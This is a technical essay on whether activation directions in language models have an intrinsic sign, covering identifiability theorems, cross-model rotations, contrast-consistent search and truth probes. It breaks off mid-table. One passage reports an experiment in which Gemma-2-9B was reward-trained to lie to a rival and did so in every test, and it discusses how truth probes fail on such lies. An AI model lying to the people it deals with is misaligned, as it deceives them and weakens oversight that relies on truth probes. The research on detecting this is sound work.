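Asking about orientation means comparing v with −v in one model with fixed weights. A reparametrisation doesn't make that comparison, because it changes the weights along with the vector. An orientation fails to be intrinsic only if some symmetry turns v into −v while preserving both the weights, apart from the order of interchangeable hidden units, and the distribution of activations over the data. Given such a symmetry, any fact about the model and data that holds for v also holds for −v. Without one, some fact about the model or data distinguishes v from −v.

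Two small networks illustrate the test. Each takes an input of −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally often, and stores it unchanged as its activation h. The first has two ReLU units and computes max(0, h) + max(0, −h). The second has one ReLU unit and computes max(0, h).

| Input and activation | Output of first network | Output of second network |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

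In the first network, swapping every input with its negative reverses every activation and exchanges the two hidden units. The outputs, the weights and the set of activations all stay the same. The line therefore fails the test, and any rule for picking one end would have to rely on an outside convention.

In the second network, the same swap would exchange an output of 2 for an output of 0. The line passes because the output varies at one end and stays at zero at the other. The activations are symmetric, so their skewness is zero and the sign rule from the previous section would not identify an orientation. The orientation comes entirely from the weights. Data can also supply an orientation, since the first network's line would pass if the input −2 never occurred.

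The tanh unit also has an intrinsic orientation on these inputs, even though its sign is free. When w and u are both positive, high hidden values go with high outputs. If both weights change sign, low hidden values go with high outputs instead, but the same inputs still produce those outputs. The difference between the unit's high-output end and its low-output end therefore doesn't depend on which sign we choose for the hidden value.

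Normalisation can also create an orientation. Plotted on paper, the four prompts had none, because a half turn about their centre, (3, 1), swapped the harmful pair with the harmless pair. But RMSNorm measures length from zero, so a half turn about any other point, including (3, 1), is not a symmetry of the network. The two ends of the line therefore differ inside an RMSNorm model, because the harmful end is farther from zero, but this difference has no more to do with harm than the isolated prompt did.

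The test depends on what counts as the same data. In both small networks, inputs could trade places. If each text must keep its identity, nothing can swap the well-poisoning prompt with the bread recipe, and "the end with the well-poisoning prompt" orients the line. That description is true, but it works only because someone has singled out that prompt. To test whether the model and data distinguish the two ends without such help, we have to let texts trade places.

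Even so, a trained language model is very unlikely to have an exact self-symmetry. The symmetry would have to carry the starting list of each of tens of thousands of tokens exactly onto a list in the same table, and the rest of the weights would have to match as well. Nearly every line therefore passes the exact test, including lines that correspond to no concept. Passing is weak evidence that an orientation matters, and it is more useful to ask how much the two ends differ and in what way.

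### Models trained separately

Two models trained from different random starting weights do not compute exactly the same function, so no symmetry has to connect them. They may still represent the same concepts in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that models with the same architecture differ mainly by a rotation of the residual stream. The evidence comes from a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets and from nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start.

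A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia model reconstructed the activations in most layers of another worse than a constant guess would. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two models, using their activations on the same text. After this rotation, the autoencoder accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations also looked random. By a standard measure, their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

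Good reconstruction is weak evidence that concepts match, because in the bracket model, random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations scored between 94% and 98%. A better test is whether individual features activate on the same text. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between features from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it explains part of the difference but leaves much of it unexplained.

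Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any correction, dictionary vectors from different Pythia models had close matches, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the spaces differed by a random rotation, the best matches among several thousand vectors should average below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started training from the same random values.

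The bracket experiment also shows that shared, frozen weights can hold a direction in place. McCann trained four more copies using the first model's input and output weights, which were kept frozen. A steering vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights read directly, worked in the copies without correction. At one strength, its effect was 1.02 times its effect in the original. A rotation that moved this direction would have changed what the frozen weights read, so the copies had to keep both the line and its sign. A vector for whether the brackets had already gone wrong, which depends partly on the inner layers, needed about four times the original strength.

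McCann reports that all three vectors tested in the Pythia models, which share no weights, transferred in an "inverted" way, including one for sentiment. McCann measured how far the output probabilities moved, regardless of direction, and found that they moved 1.8 to 10 times as far in the second model as in the first. This does not show whether a push toward positive sentiment became a push toward negative sentiment, as the word "inverted" suggests. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave a vector nearly perpendicular to its counterpart, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04. The unrotated vector would then be mostly irrelevant to sentiment in the second model, and reversing its sign would not fix that.

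Rotation describes the relationship between some larger models less well. Sweeney tried to predict activations in one of two separately trained models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, from activations in the other. On new text, the best rotation explained 15% of the variance, while a general linear map, which can also stretch the space, explained 47%. Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, without any other change, did worse than a constant guess. Models that descend from the same base model are much closer, with 96% to 100% of their coordinates keeping both their place and their sign through further training. A vector found in a base model therefore usually keeps its orientation in the chat model built from it.

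A small set of coordinates corresponded across separate training runs. In the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Sweeney found 28 pairs out of 896 that matched consistently on three kinds of text, ten of them with opposite signs. For those ten, raising the first model's coordinate and lowering the second's shifted the outputs in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.19, while raising both gave a correlation of about −0.01. The positive end of each coordinate in one model therefore corresponded to the negative end in the other, judging by their effects on the output.

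Rotation works better for vectors defined by their effect on output words. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, gave each word the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between pairs of language models on 6,000 words, allowing reflections, and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors rotated into a Llama model scored an average of 5.6 points lower than the model's own on faithfulness to the concept.

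Murphy and Brostow also carried a direction between models of different kinds. They subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated the result into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also accepts images. Adding it to the model's representation of a photograph of a dog changed the answer from "dog" to "elephant". If the rotation had reversed the vector, it would have pushed the answer toward "dog". The rotation was fitted by matching more than a thousand words other than these two between the models, and those matches were enough to preserve the vector's sign as well as its axis.

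## What predicting the next word fixes

Murphy and Brostow's experiment has a theoretical counterpart in a theorem about models that make the same predictions. The theorem follows from the rule a language model uses to turn its last activation into probabilities.

### From vectors to probabilities

By the last layer, a model has condensed the text so far, x, into a single context vector, f(x). It also stores a word vector, g(y), for every token y in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the score for y as the next token, and the scores determine the probabilities:

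p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

The symbol ∝ means that the model divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The total cancels when we compare two words in the same context, which leaves a simple formula for the log-odds (the logarithm of how many times likelier one word is than the other):

log [p(good|x) / p(bad|x)] = f(x) · (g(good) − g(bad))

Suppose f(x) = (1, 2) and the word difference g(good) − g(bad) is (0.5, 0.25). The log-odds are 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, so "good" is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as "bad".

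### Two models with the same predictions

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that if two models' vectors have the same number of coordinates and the models give every word the same probability in every context, then a single invertible linear map turns one model's context vectors into the other's.

The proof amounts to solving a set of equations. In the first model, let "good" minus "bad" be (0.5, 0.25) and "cat" minus "dog" be (0, 1). In the second model, let the same differences be (1, 0) and (0, 2). In the first model, the context (1, 2) gives log-odds of 1 for "good" over "bad" and 2 for "cat" over "dog". The second model must give the same log-odds, so its context vector must be (1, 1). In general, a context (a, b) in the first model corresponds to (0.5a + 0.25b, 0.5b) in the second. This formula is linear, and the same formula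 applies to every context.

This works only if the word differences point in enough different directions. If "cat" minus "dog" were (1, 0.5), it would lie on the same line as "good" minus "bad", and the second pair would add no information. Each pair would have the same log-odds in context (1, 2) as in context (2, 0). Roeder and colleagues therefore assume a diversity condition, which requires a model whose vectors have M coordinates to have M word differences, none of which is a combination of the others. That takes at least M + 1 words. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider the condition easy to meet for GPT-2, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens far exceeds the number of coordinates.

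Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have vectors of different sizes. Suppose context vectors have a third coordinate, but every word vector has the same number in that position. The third coordinate then doesn't affect the log-odds, so two models can make identical predictions even if their third coordinates are unrelated. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products, in a way that preserves those products. The remaining parts can differ in any way. If a linear probe can read the answer to a question from the parts that affect the dot products in one model, a linear probe can do so in every model with the same predictions.

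These theorems cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues criticise papers that cite such results to support claims about middle layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives an approximate result for inner layers. How closely it holds depends on how much the rest of the network distorts distances between activations. The result does not rule out rotations or the changes that reparametrising hidden layers allows.

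### Flipping both vectors

Multiplying by −1 is an invertible linear map, so the theorem allows a second model in which every context vector and every word vector is reversed. Reversing only the context vectors or only the word vectors would change the predictions.

| Context vector | "good" minus "bad" | Log-odds | Chance of "good" if the next word is one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.25) | 1 | 73% |
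| (−1, −2) | (−0.5, −0.25) | 1 | 73% |
| (−1, −2) | (0.5, 0.25) | −1 | 27% |

Other linear maps behave the same way. If a map doubles the first coordinate of the context vector, the first coordinate of the word difference must halve, so the product (2, 2) · (0.25, 0.25) is still 1. The model's predictions therefore fix the sign of f · (g(good) − g(bad)), which is positive when "good" is more likely than "bad" and negative when it is less likely.

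The predictions also determine whether two word differences point the same way. Marconato and colleagues call two differences, such as "easy" minus "easiest" and "lucky" minus "luckiest", parallel if one is a nonzero multiple of the other. The multiple can be negative, so parallel differences can point in opposite directions. But Marconato and colleagues also show that the same multiple relates the log-odds of the two pairs in every context. If the multiple is 2 in one model, it is therefore 2 in every model that makes the same predictions, and no linear map can make it negative.

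This condition is hard for value words to meet. "Good" minus "bad" is parallel to "kind" minus "cruel" only if every context that favours "bad" also favours "cruel" in proportion (or "kind", if the multiple is negative). A sentence that begins "My broken leg feels" strongly favours "bad" over "good", but it barely affects the choice between "cruel" and "kind". The differences between such pairs can therefore lie along a single line only approximately.

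### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Next-word training reduces this divergence between the model and its training text. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map connects their context vectors. In their construction, both models give the highest probability to the same word in each context but arrange their word vectors differently. As the word vectors get longer, that word's probability approaches 1 in both models and the divergence shrinks toward zero, but the arrangements remain as different as before.

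Signs can differ in the same way. Suppose that, in some context, one model gives "good" a probability of 0.02% and "bad" 0.01%, and another model gives the reverse. This adds only 0.00007 to the KL divergence, but the log-odds of "good" over "bad" are 0.69 in the first model and −0.69 in the second. Training therefore does little to fix the sign in contexts where neither word is likely.

The guarantee is better under a stricter measure, which compares two models' scores for all words, including unlikely ones. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if these scores are close, a linear map approximately converts one model's context vectors into the other's. The paper also shows that a small KL divergence implies close scores if no word's probability falls below some minimum τ. But the bound on the squared distance between scores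 is the divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 words, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee from KL divergence useless in practice.

In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained models came closer to a linear relationship as networks and datasets grew. This suggests that large language models may be near the ideal case, although the theorems do not guarantee it.

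### Concepts as ordered pairs

So far the vectors have stood for individual words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a direction for a whole concept. They treat a binary concept as an ordered pair of values, such as male ⇒ female, where male is 0 and female is 1. Each concept has pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A vector represents the concept if, for every pair, subtracting the 0 word's vector from the 1 word's vector gives a positive multiple of it.

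Park and colleagues explain that the order of a concept's two values "makes the sign of a representation meaningful". Reversing the definition from bad ⇒ good to good ⇒ bad gives the opposite ray. The theory therefore gives a canonical direction once someone has chosen which value is 1, but it does not determine that choice.

Training may still explain why the differences point the same way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* analyses a simplified version of next-word training in which the context vectors stay fixed. As training continues, the cosine between any two differences for the same concept approaches 1, so they increasingly point in the same direction.

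Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words, leaving out one pair, and checked whether the difference for that pair pointed the same way. For every concept except thing ⇒ part, the left-out pairs matched the average direction much more closely than random word pairs did. Most of the concepts were grammatical or factual, and none was good versus bad.

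Some value concepts are hard to express as pairs of words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Word pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also neighbouring playing cards. Nguyen and Leng instead use a version of the difference in means that rescales the difference for each pair of contrasting prompts before summing the results. This extends the method to truthfulness, but people still decide which prompts are positive.

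Other concepts, such as whether a word names an animal, have no natural second value. Park et al. extend the theory to these cases in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

A concept may also have a different ray in each setting. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for a direction from clean to dirty in vision models. In a CLIP-type model, which learns from images paired with text, changes from clean to dirty had an average cosine of 0.35 to 0.62 with the direction for the same setting, such as kitchens or carpets. Between settings, the average cosine never exceeded 0.25. The direction may be more consistent in language models, because people use the same word, "dirty", for carpets and kitchens. But "good" applies to things as different as soup, arguments and people, so this is worth testing for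 value words too.

### The causal inner product

A word difference, like a probe, reads a context vector, while a steering vector changes one. Word differences and steering vectors are lists of numbers of the same length, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. Yao and colleagues show that converting one into the other independently of the coordinates requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

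The usual rule isn't always right. Suppose that "good" minus "bad" is (0.5, 0.25), as before, and a French word minus its English translation is (1, −1). Adding (0.5, 0.25) to a context vector raises the log-odds of "good" over "bad" by 0.31. It also raises the log-odds of the French word over the English one by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which we didn't want.

Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles. In the example, weighting the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 4 puts the two concepts at right angles. These weights turn the word difference into the steering vector (2 × 0.5, 4 × 0.25) = (1, 1). Adding this vector raises the log-odds of "good" by 0.75 and leaves the log-odds of French unchanged.

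Park and colleagues estimated the inner product for LLaMA-2 from how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary. They then steered the phrase "Long live the" from male toward female. Steering changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

The choice of inner product affects which other concepts change, but it cannot reverse the steering vector's effect on its own concept. The dot product of a word difference with its steering vector is the difference's squared length under the chosen inner product (here, 2 × 0.5² + 4 × 0.25² = 0.75), which is always positive. The order of subtraction therefore determines the sign, and "good" minus "bad" gives a vector that favours "good" under every inner product, at least at the last layer.

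Park and colleagues found that most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues describe a weakness in this evidence for the inner product, which is that most pairs of random vectors are also nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. This objection applies to the angles, not the signs.

### Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout a corpus

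In each case so far, a person chose the order of the pair. To find out whether the text itself favours an order, we can imagine swapping every "good" and "bad" in a training corpus, then training a model on the result.

A model handles tokens as identification numbers, so the replacement only exchanges two numbers. If we also exchange the two tokens' starting vectors and keep everything else about the training the same, every training step is the same calculation with the two tokens exchanged. Training then produces the same network with two entries exchanged in its word tables. The vector for "good" minus "bad" is now (−0.5, −0.25) instead of (0.5, 0.25), and the new model continues "The holiday was ruined, so she felt" with "good", where the original would use "bad".

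This conclusion is exact if we swap tokens, but not if we swap spellings. With swapped spellings, "good" would no longer rhyme with "wood" in poems, and the text might split into different tokens.

The experiment shows that neither end of the line has any special connection to the English word "good", but the text may still distinguish the ends in other ways. In the swapped corpus, "good" appears alongside "cruel" and "rotten", so a reader who knew the other words would notice the exchange at once. To remove these clues, we have to swap everything that goes with the two words, such as "kind" with "cruel". "She said the soup was delicious and asked for more" then becomes "She said the soup was disgusting and pushed the bowl away", which is ordinary English.

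If every sentence had an equally common mirror image of this kind, swapping them all would leave the corpus's statistics unchanged. No rule based on the text alone could then pick out one end. This is the test applied earlier to the small networks. English differs from its mirror image in several ways.

### How language treats the two ends differently

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed the "Pollyanna hypothesis" that people everywhere use positive words more often, and in more varied ways, than negative ones. They supported it with data from a range of languages.

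Later researchers tested the idea on much larger collections of text. In 2012 David Garcia, Antonios Garas and Frank Schweitzer combined pleasantness ratings for English, German and Spanish words with data on how often those words appear online. The lists of rated words were roughly balanced between positive and negative, but people used the positive words more. In 2015 Peter Dodds and colleagues collected about five million ratings of the most common words in 24 collections of text, covering ten languages. In every collection, the typical word was rated above neutral. They gave each common word equal weight, so their result shows that more of the common words are positive, whereas the 2012 study measured how often people use positive words.

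The grammar of "good" and "bad" is also asymmetric. "How good is it?" is a neutral question that can naturally be answered "terrible", while "How bad is it?" usually suggests that the speaker expects something bad. Linguists call the word in the neutral question unmarked, and "good" is unmarked in most contexts.

English speakers also often make a negative word by negating a positive one, as in "unhappy" and "unkind", but they seldom do the reverse, so English has no "unsad" or "uncruel". "Not good" usually means bad, whereas "not bad" is often faint praise. Text with positive and negative words fully swapped would contain "unsad" in place of "unhappy", and its neutral question would be "How bad is it?" rather than "How good is it?"

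A model that predicts text well has to reproduce these patterns. If "good" is more common than "bad" in the corpus, the model must on average give it a higher probability. This is a fact about predictions, so no linear map of the vectors changes it. A researcher who knew no English could replace the words with code numbers and still find the end with the more common word, the neutral question and the negating prefix. The ends therefore differ in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. In the fully swapped corpus, the same rule would pick the word spelled "bad", because that word would be used the way "good" is used now.

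The word vectors may reflect frequency directly. In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found a concept that runs from common words to rarer words with a similar meaning, such as from "bad" to "terrible". Part of the difference between the vectors for "good" and "bad" may therefore reflect how common each word is, and a researcher who found a lopsided value direction would need to rule this out.

None of these patterns is specific to value. "How long is it?" and "How old is she?" are neutral questions, but long is not better than short, and old is not better than young. The patterns also have exceptions among value words. "How bad is the pain?" is an ordinary question, while "How good is the pain?" sounds odd. English writers use "war" more often than "peace", so a rule that always chose the more common word would make war the good end. Like the skewness rule, such a rule also depends on the sample,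 since "bad" may well outnumber "good" in a collection of complaints.

The text's descriptions of what people do are better evidence about value. People finish soup they call delicious, push away soup they call disgusting, thank others for kindness and complain about cruelty. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned which end of the scale people tend to seek. This is knowledge about people, and a model can have it without sharing their preferences, just as an anthropologist can learn which foods a village prizes without coming to like them.

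Next-word training does not itself favour the good end of a value-related direction. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gave that word a probability of 60%, the penalty is the same whether the word is "good" or "bad". If the author of a passage enjoys cruelty, the model gets the lowest penalty by predicting praise for it. In the training run with "good" and "bad" swapped, the penalties are the same at every step, although the model learns to use "bad" for praise.

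## Probes: where the sign of a truth or safety score comes from

As the four prompts showed, a supervised probe, which learns from labelled examples, takes its sign from the labels. If a probe trained without labels still gave high scores to true statements, or to safe ones, that would be evidence of an orientation in the model itself.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known method of this kind in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false, including on questions that people cannot answer well enough to label.

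Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but CCS trains the probe without labels that mark which one.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. If p₊ is the number for the "Yes" text and p₋ the number for the "No" text, training tries to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

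- The consistency loss is (p₊ + p₋ − 1)². It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation.
- The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of p₊ and p₋. It discourages the useless solution of giving every text a probability of 0.5.

After training, the answer comes from the text with the higher number. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this depends only on the displacement from the "No" activation to the "Yes" activation. The answer is yes if the dot product of this displacement and the probe's weights is positive, so reversing the sign of the weights reverses every answer.

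CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias toward one answer.

### Why the losses leave the sign open

We can reverse a CCS probe by replacing p with 1 − p for every text. The consistency loss does not change, because (1 − p₊) + (1 − p₋) − 1 equals −(p₊ + p₋ − 1), and squaring removes the minus sign. If p₊ and p₋ add up to 1, reversing the probe swaps their values. The smaller value is then the same as before, so the confidence loss doesn't change either.

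If a probe's two outputs for a contrast pair don't add up to 1, reversing the probe changes the confidence loss. Each pair of rows below shows a probe's outputs for one contrast pair, then the reversed probe's outputs.

| p for the true text | p for the false text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
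| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The total loss is lower for whichever version of the probe, original or reversed, gives lower probabilities overall. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe this as a quirk of the formula. For example, a probe that must give every text the same number does best with 0.4, although nothing favours 0.4 over 0.6. They correct this by squaring the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ instead, so that reversing a probe never affects its loss.

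The quirk does not help to find the truth, because it favours the wrong probe in the third and fourth rows and the right probe in the last two. Swapping the two numbers in a pair also leaves the loss unchanged, so 0.8 for the true text and 0.1 for the false one gives the same loss as the reverse. A formula with this property cannot reward a probe for giving the higher number to the true text.

### Ways to settle the sign

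Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not determine which of a probe's outputs means "yes". They scored each probe both ways against the correct labels and kept the higher accuracy. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it can raise the measured accuracy substantially. Fry and colleagues tested random vectors as probes on three models and five datasets. The vectors averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for supervised probes. Without labels to choose the sign, their expected accuracy would have been 50%, because a random vector is equally likely to point either way.

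*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) separates finding a line from choosing its sign. The method takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the line along which these differences are largest. Vicidomini proves that swapping the true and false sentences within any of the pairs leaves the line unchanged, because it only turns a difference d into −d. The method then uses labels to choose one sign for the whole line. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a true sentence from new pairs scored above a false one with probability 0.938. Someone still had to know the facts to write the pairs, so finding the line is label-free only in a limited sense.

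Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels, in principle. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Spain" in the other. If the groups correspond to true and false, exactly one of the statements is true, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false. The group that contains this combined statement is the false group. Joining the two statements with "or" gives a true statement, which should fall in the other group.

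This proposal comes closer to an intrinsic orientation than the others because statements at the two ends combine differently. Someone who knew no English could see that joining a statement from each end with one word produces a compound at the first end, while joining them with another word produces a compound at the second. But they would have to know that the first word means "and" to call the first end "false". If we swapped true and false throughout, "and" would behave as "or" does now.

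The method works only if the model represents combined statements along the same line as simple ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers some support for this in Llama-3.1-8B, where probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did better with "and" on several topics.

Causal evidence can show that a model uses a truth direction, but it is less useful for determining the direction's sign. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama-2-13B a premise followed by a conclusion and pushed the premise's activation toward the "false" end of a truth direction. The probe's score fell for conclusions that followed from the premise, by about ten percentage points at most, and rose for conclusions that contradicted it. This is evidence that the model uses the line on which the direction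 lies when it draws inferences. But reversing the vector would reverse both the push and the probe's score, so the experiment would give the same results with the "true" and "false" labels on the wrong ends.

Safety scores have the same ambiguity. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) applied CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models. The losses can separate the two groups but cannot determine which one is safe. A modified version of the conjunction rule might resolve this. A text that contains both a bread recipe and instructions for poisoning a well is harmful, so the group that mixed texts fall into would be the harmful one.

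### Features that pass for knowledge

Even with the right sign, a CCS probe may not measure truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can bring both CCS losses to zero by tracking any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether the number of letters is even. Such a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. It would then give 1 to the "Yes" text for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats insects?", since each has 14 letters.

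They also prove that reversing the probe on any subset of questions leaves the corrected loss unchanged, so the overall sign is only one of many things the loss does not determine. But a linear probe cannot produce most of these patterns of reversal, and the theorems do not establish which one training will produce.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many detected the added word with 100% accuracy. In another test, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The probes may only have been detecting whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word in the answer.

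In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that described Alice as an anti-capitalist who classifies texts correctly, except that she refuses to label anything a company. They chose each probe's sign using only the texts about other topics. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies. The conjunction method would not prevent this, because Alice's beliefs can satisfy the rules for "and" and "or" just as well as the truth can.

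CCS also assumes that every statement is either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that probes should allow for statements that are neither, and that truth and falsehood need not be opposite ends of one direction.

### Labels that fix the sign on some texts only

A sign learned from labelled data can also be wrong for sentences unlike those in the training set. Vicidomini trained a truth direction on affirmative statements. On new affirmative statements, a true one scored above a false one with probability 0.981. On negated statements, such as "The Sun is not a planet", that probability was 0.079, so false statements usually scored higher than true ones.

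The direction that separates true from false statements also depends on the layer. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, this direction for statements about cities is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions become perpendicular deeper in the model, then align in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar change. At layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated statements explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a general direction that works on both negated and non-negated statements. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger.

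In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to find out why a truth probe can reverse. The prompt gives a model a secret, either 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model earns reward for telling the ally the truth and for lying to the rival. After training, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival in every test.

A truth probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 (chance is 0.5) on conversations with the rival. With the ally, the true value is also the answer that the game calls for, so the training labels fit both. With the rival, the game calls for the opposite of the true value, so a probe that follows the required answer gets the truth backwards. The low score therefore need not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth.

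Jayabahu then trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, which raised the AUROC to 1.000. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the old and new probe directions in the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the new probe was not just the old one reversed, which would give −1. The new probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating the labels.

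### Answer mass

The same ambiguity affects ordinary question-answering tests, because a capable model usually gives the correct answer the highest probability. A probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones could therefore be tracking probability rather than correctness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness, safety and social bias all track probability.

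Their central quantity is an answer's mass, the total probability of all the texts that give that answer. When asked how many eggs are in six dozen, a model might reply with "72", "There are 72 eggs", or several lines of working that end in 72. Yu and colleagues call the set of all such replies the answer's basin. If the replies in the basin have a combined probability of 70%, the answer has a mass of 0.7.

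For open questions, they estimate mass by sampling many replies and counting how often each answer appears. For multiple-choice questions, they estimate it from the model's scores for the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options so that no answer benefits from its position.

The hypothesis is that one direction, shared across questions, ranks the possible answers to each question by probability mass, with more probable answers always farther along it. This describes a ray, because reversing the vector would reverse the ranking. The masses come from the model's output, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment of correctness, and no reparametrisation can change them. If the hypothesis is right, the line has an intrinsic orientation toward more probable answers.

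Yu and colleagues also propose that another direction, in the activation just before the model answers, tracks how concentrated the answers are. Concentration here is the chance that two independent replies agree. If three possible answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that chance is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

The experiments used four models without chat training, Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion). The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias), SafetyBench (safety) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Given two new questions, a linear probe correctly identified the one with more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% by chance.

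### Training on agreement and on conflict

To separate correctness from probability, Yu and colleagues made two training sets of answer pairs. The correct answer was much more probable than the wrong one in the aligned set, and much less probable in the conflicting set. The correct answer was the positive example in both, so a probe that learned correctness should have worked about equally well after training on either.

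The baseline for the probes chooses the answer whose wording has the highest average probability per token. On ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench, the probes did better than this baseline after aligned training and worse after conflicting training, for all four models. The labels meant the same thing in both kinds of training, but their relation to mass changed which answers the probes scored highest on new questions.

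Falling below the baseline is weaker evidence than a full reversal. On ARC-Challenge, the baseline is right 50% to 65% of the time and random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a probe could do worse than the baseline and still favour correct answers.

The effect was smaller on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 worked solutions per question from a 3-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.7% of the 188 test questions after aligned training and 70.7% after conflicting training, a difference of 15 questions.

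Yu and colleagues removed the contrast between correct and wrong answers by training probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. They then checked how often the highest-scoring answer to a new question was correct.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, wrong-answer probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, wrong-answer probe |
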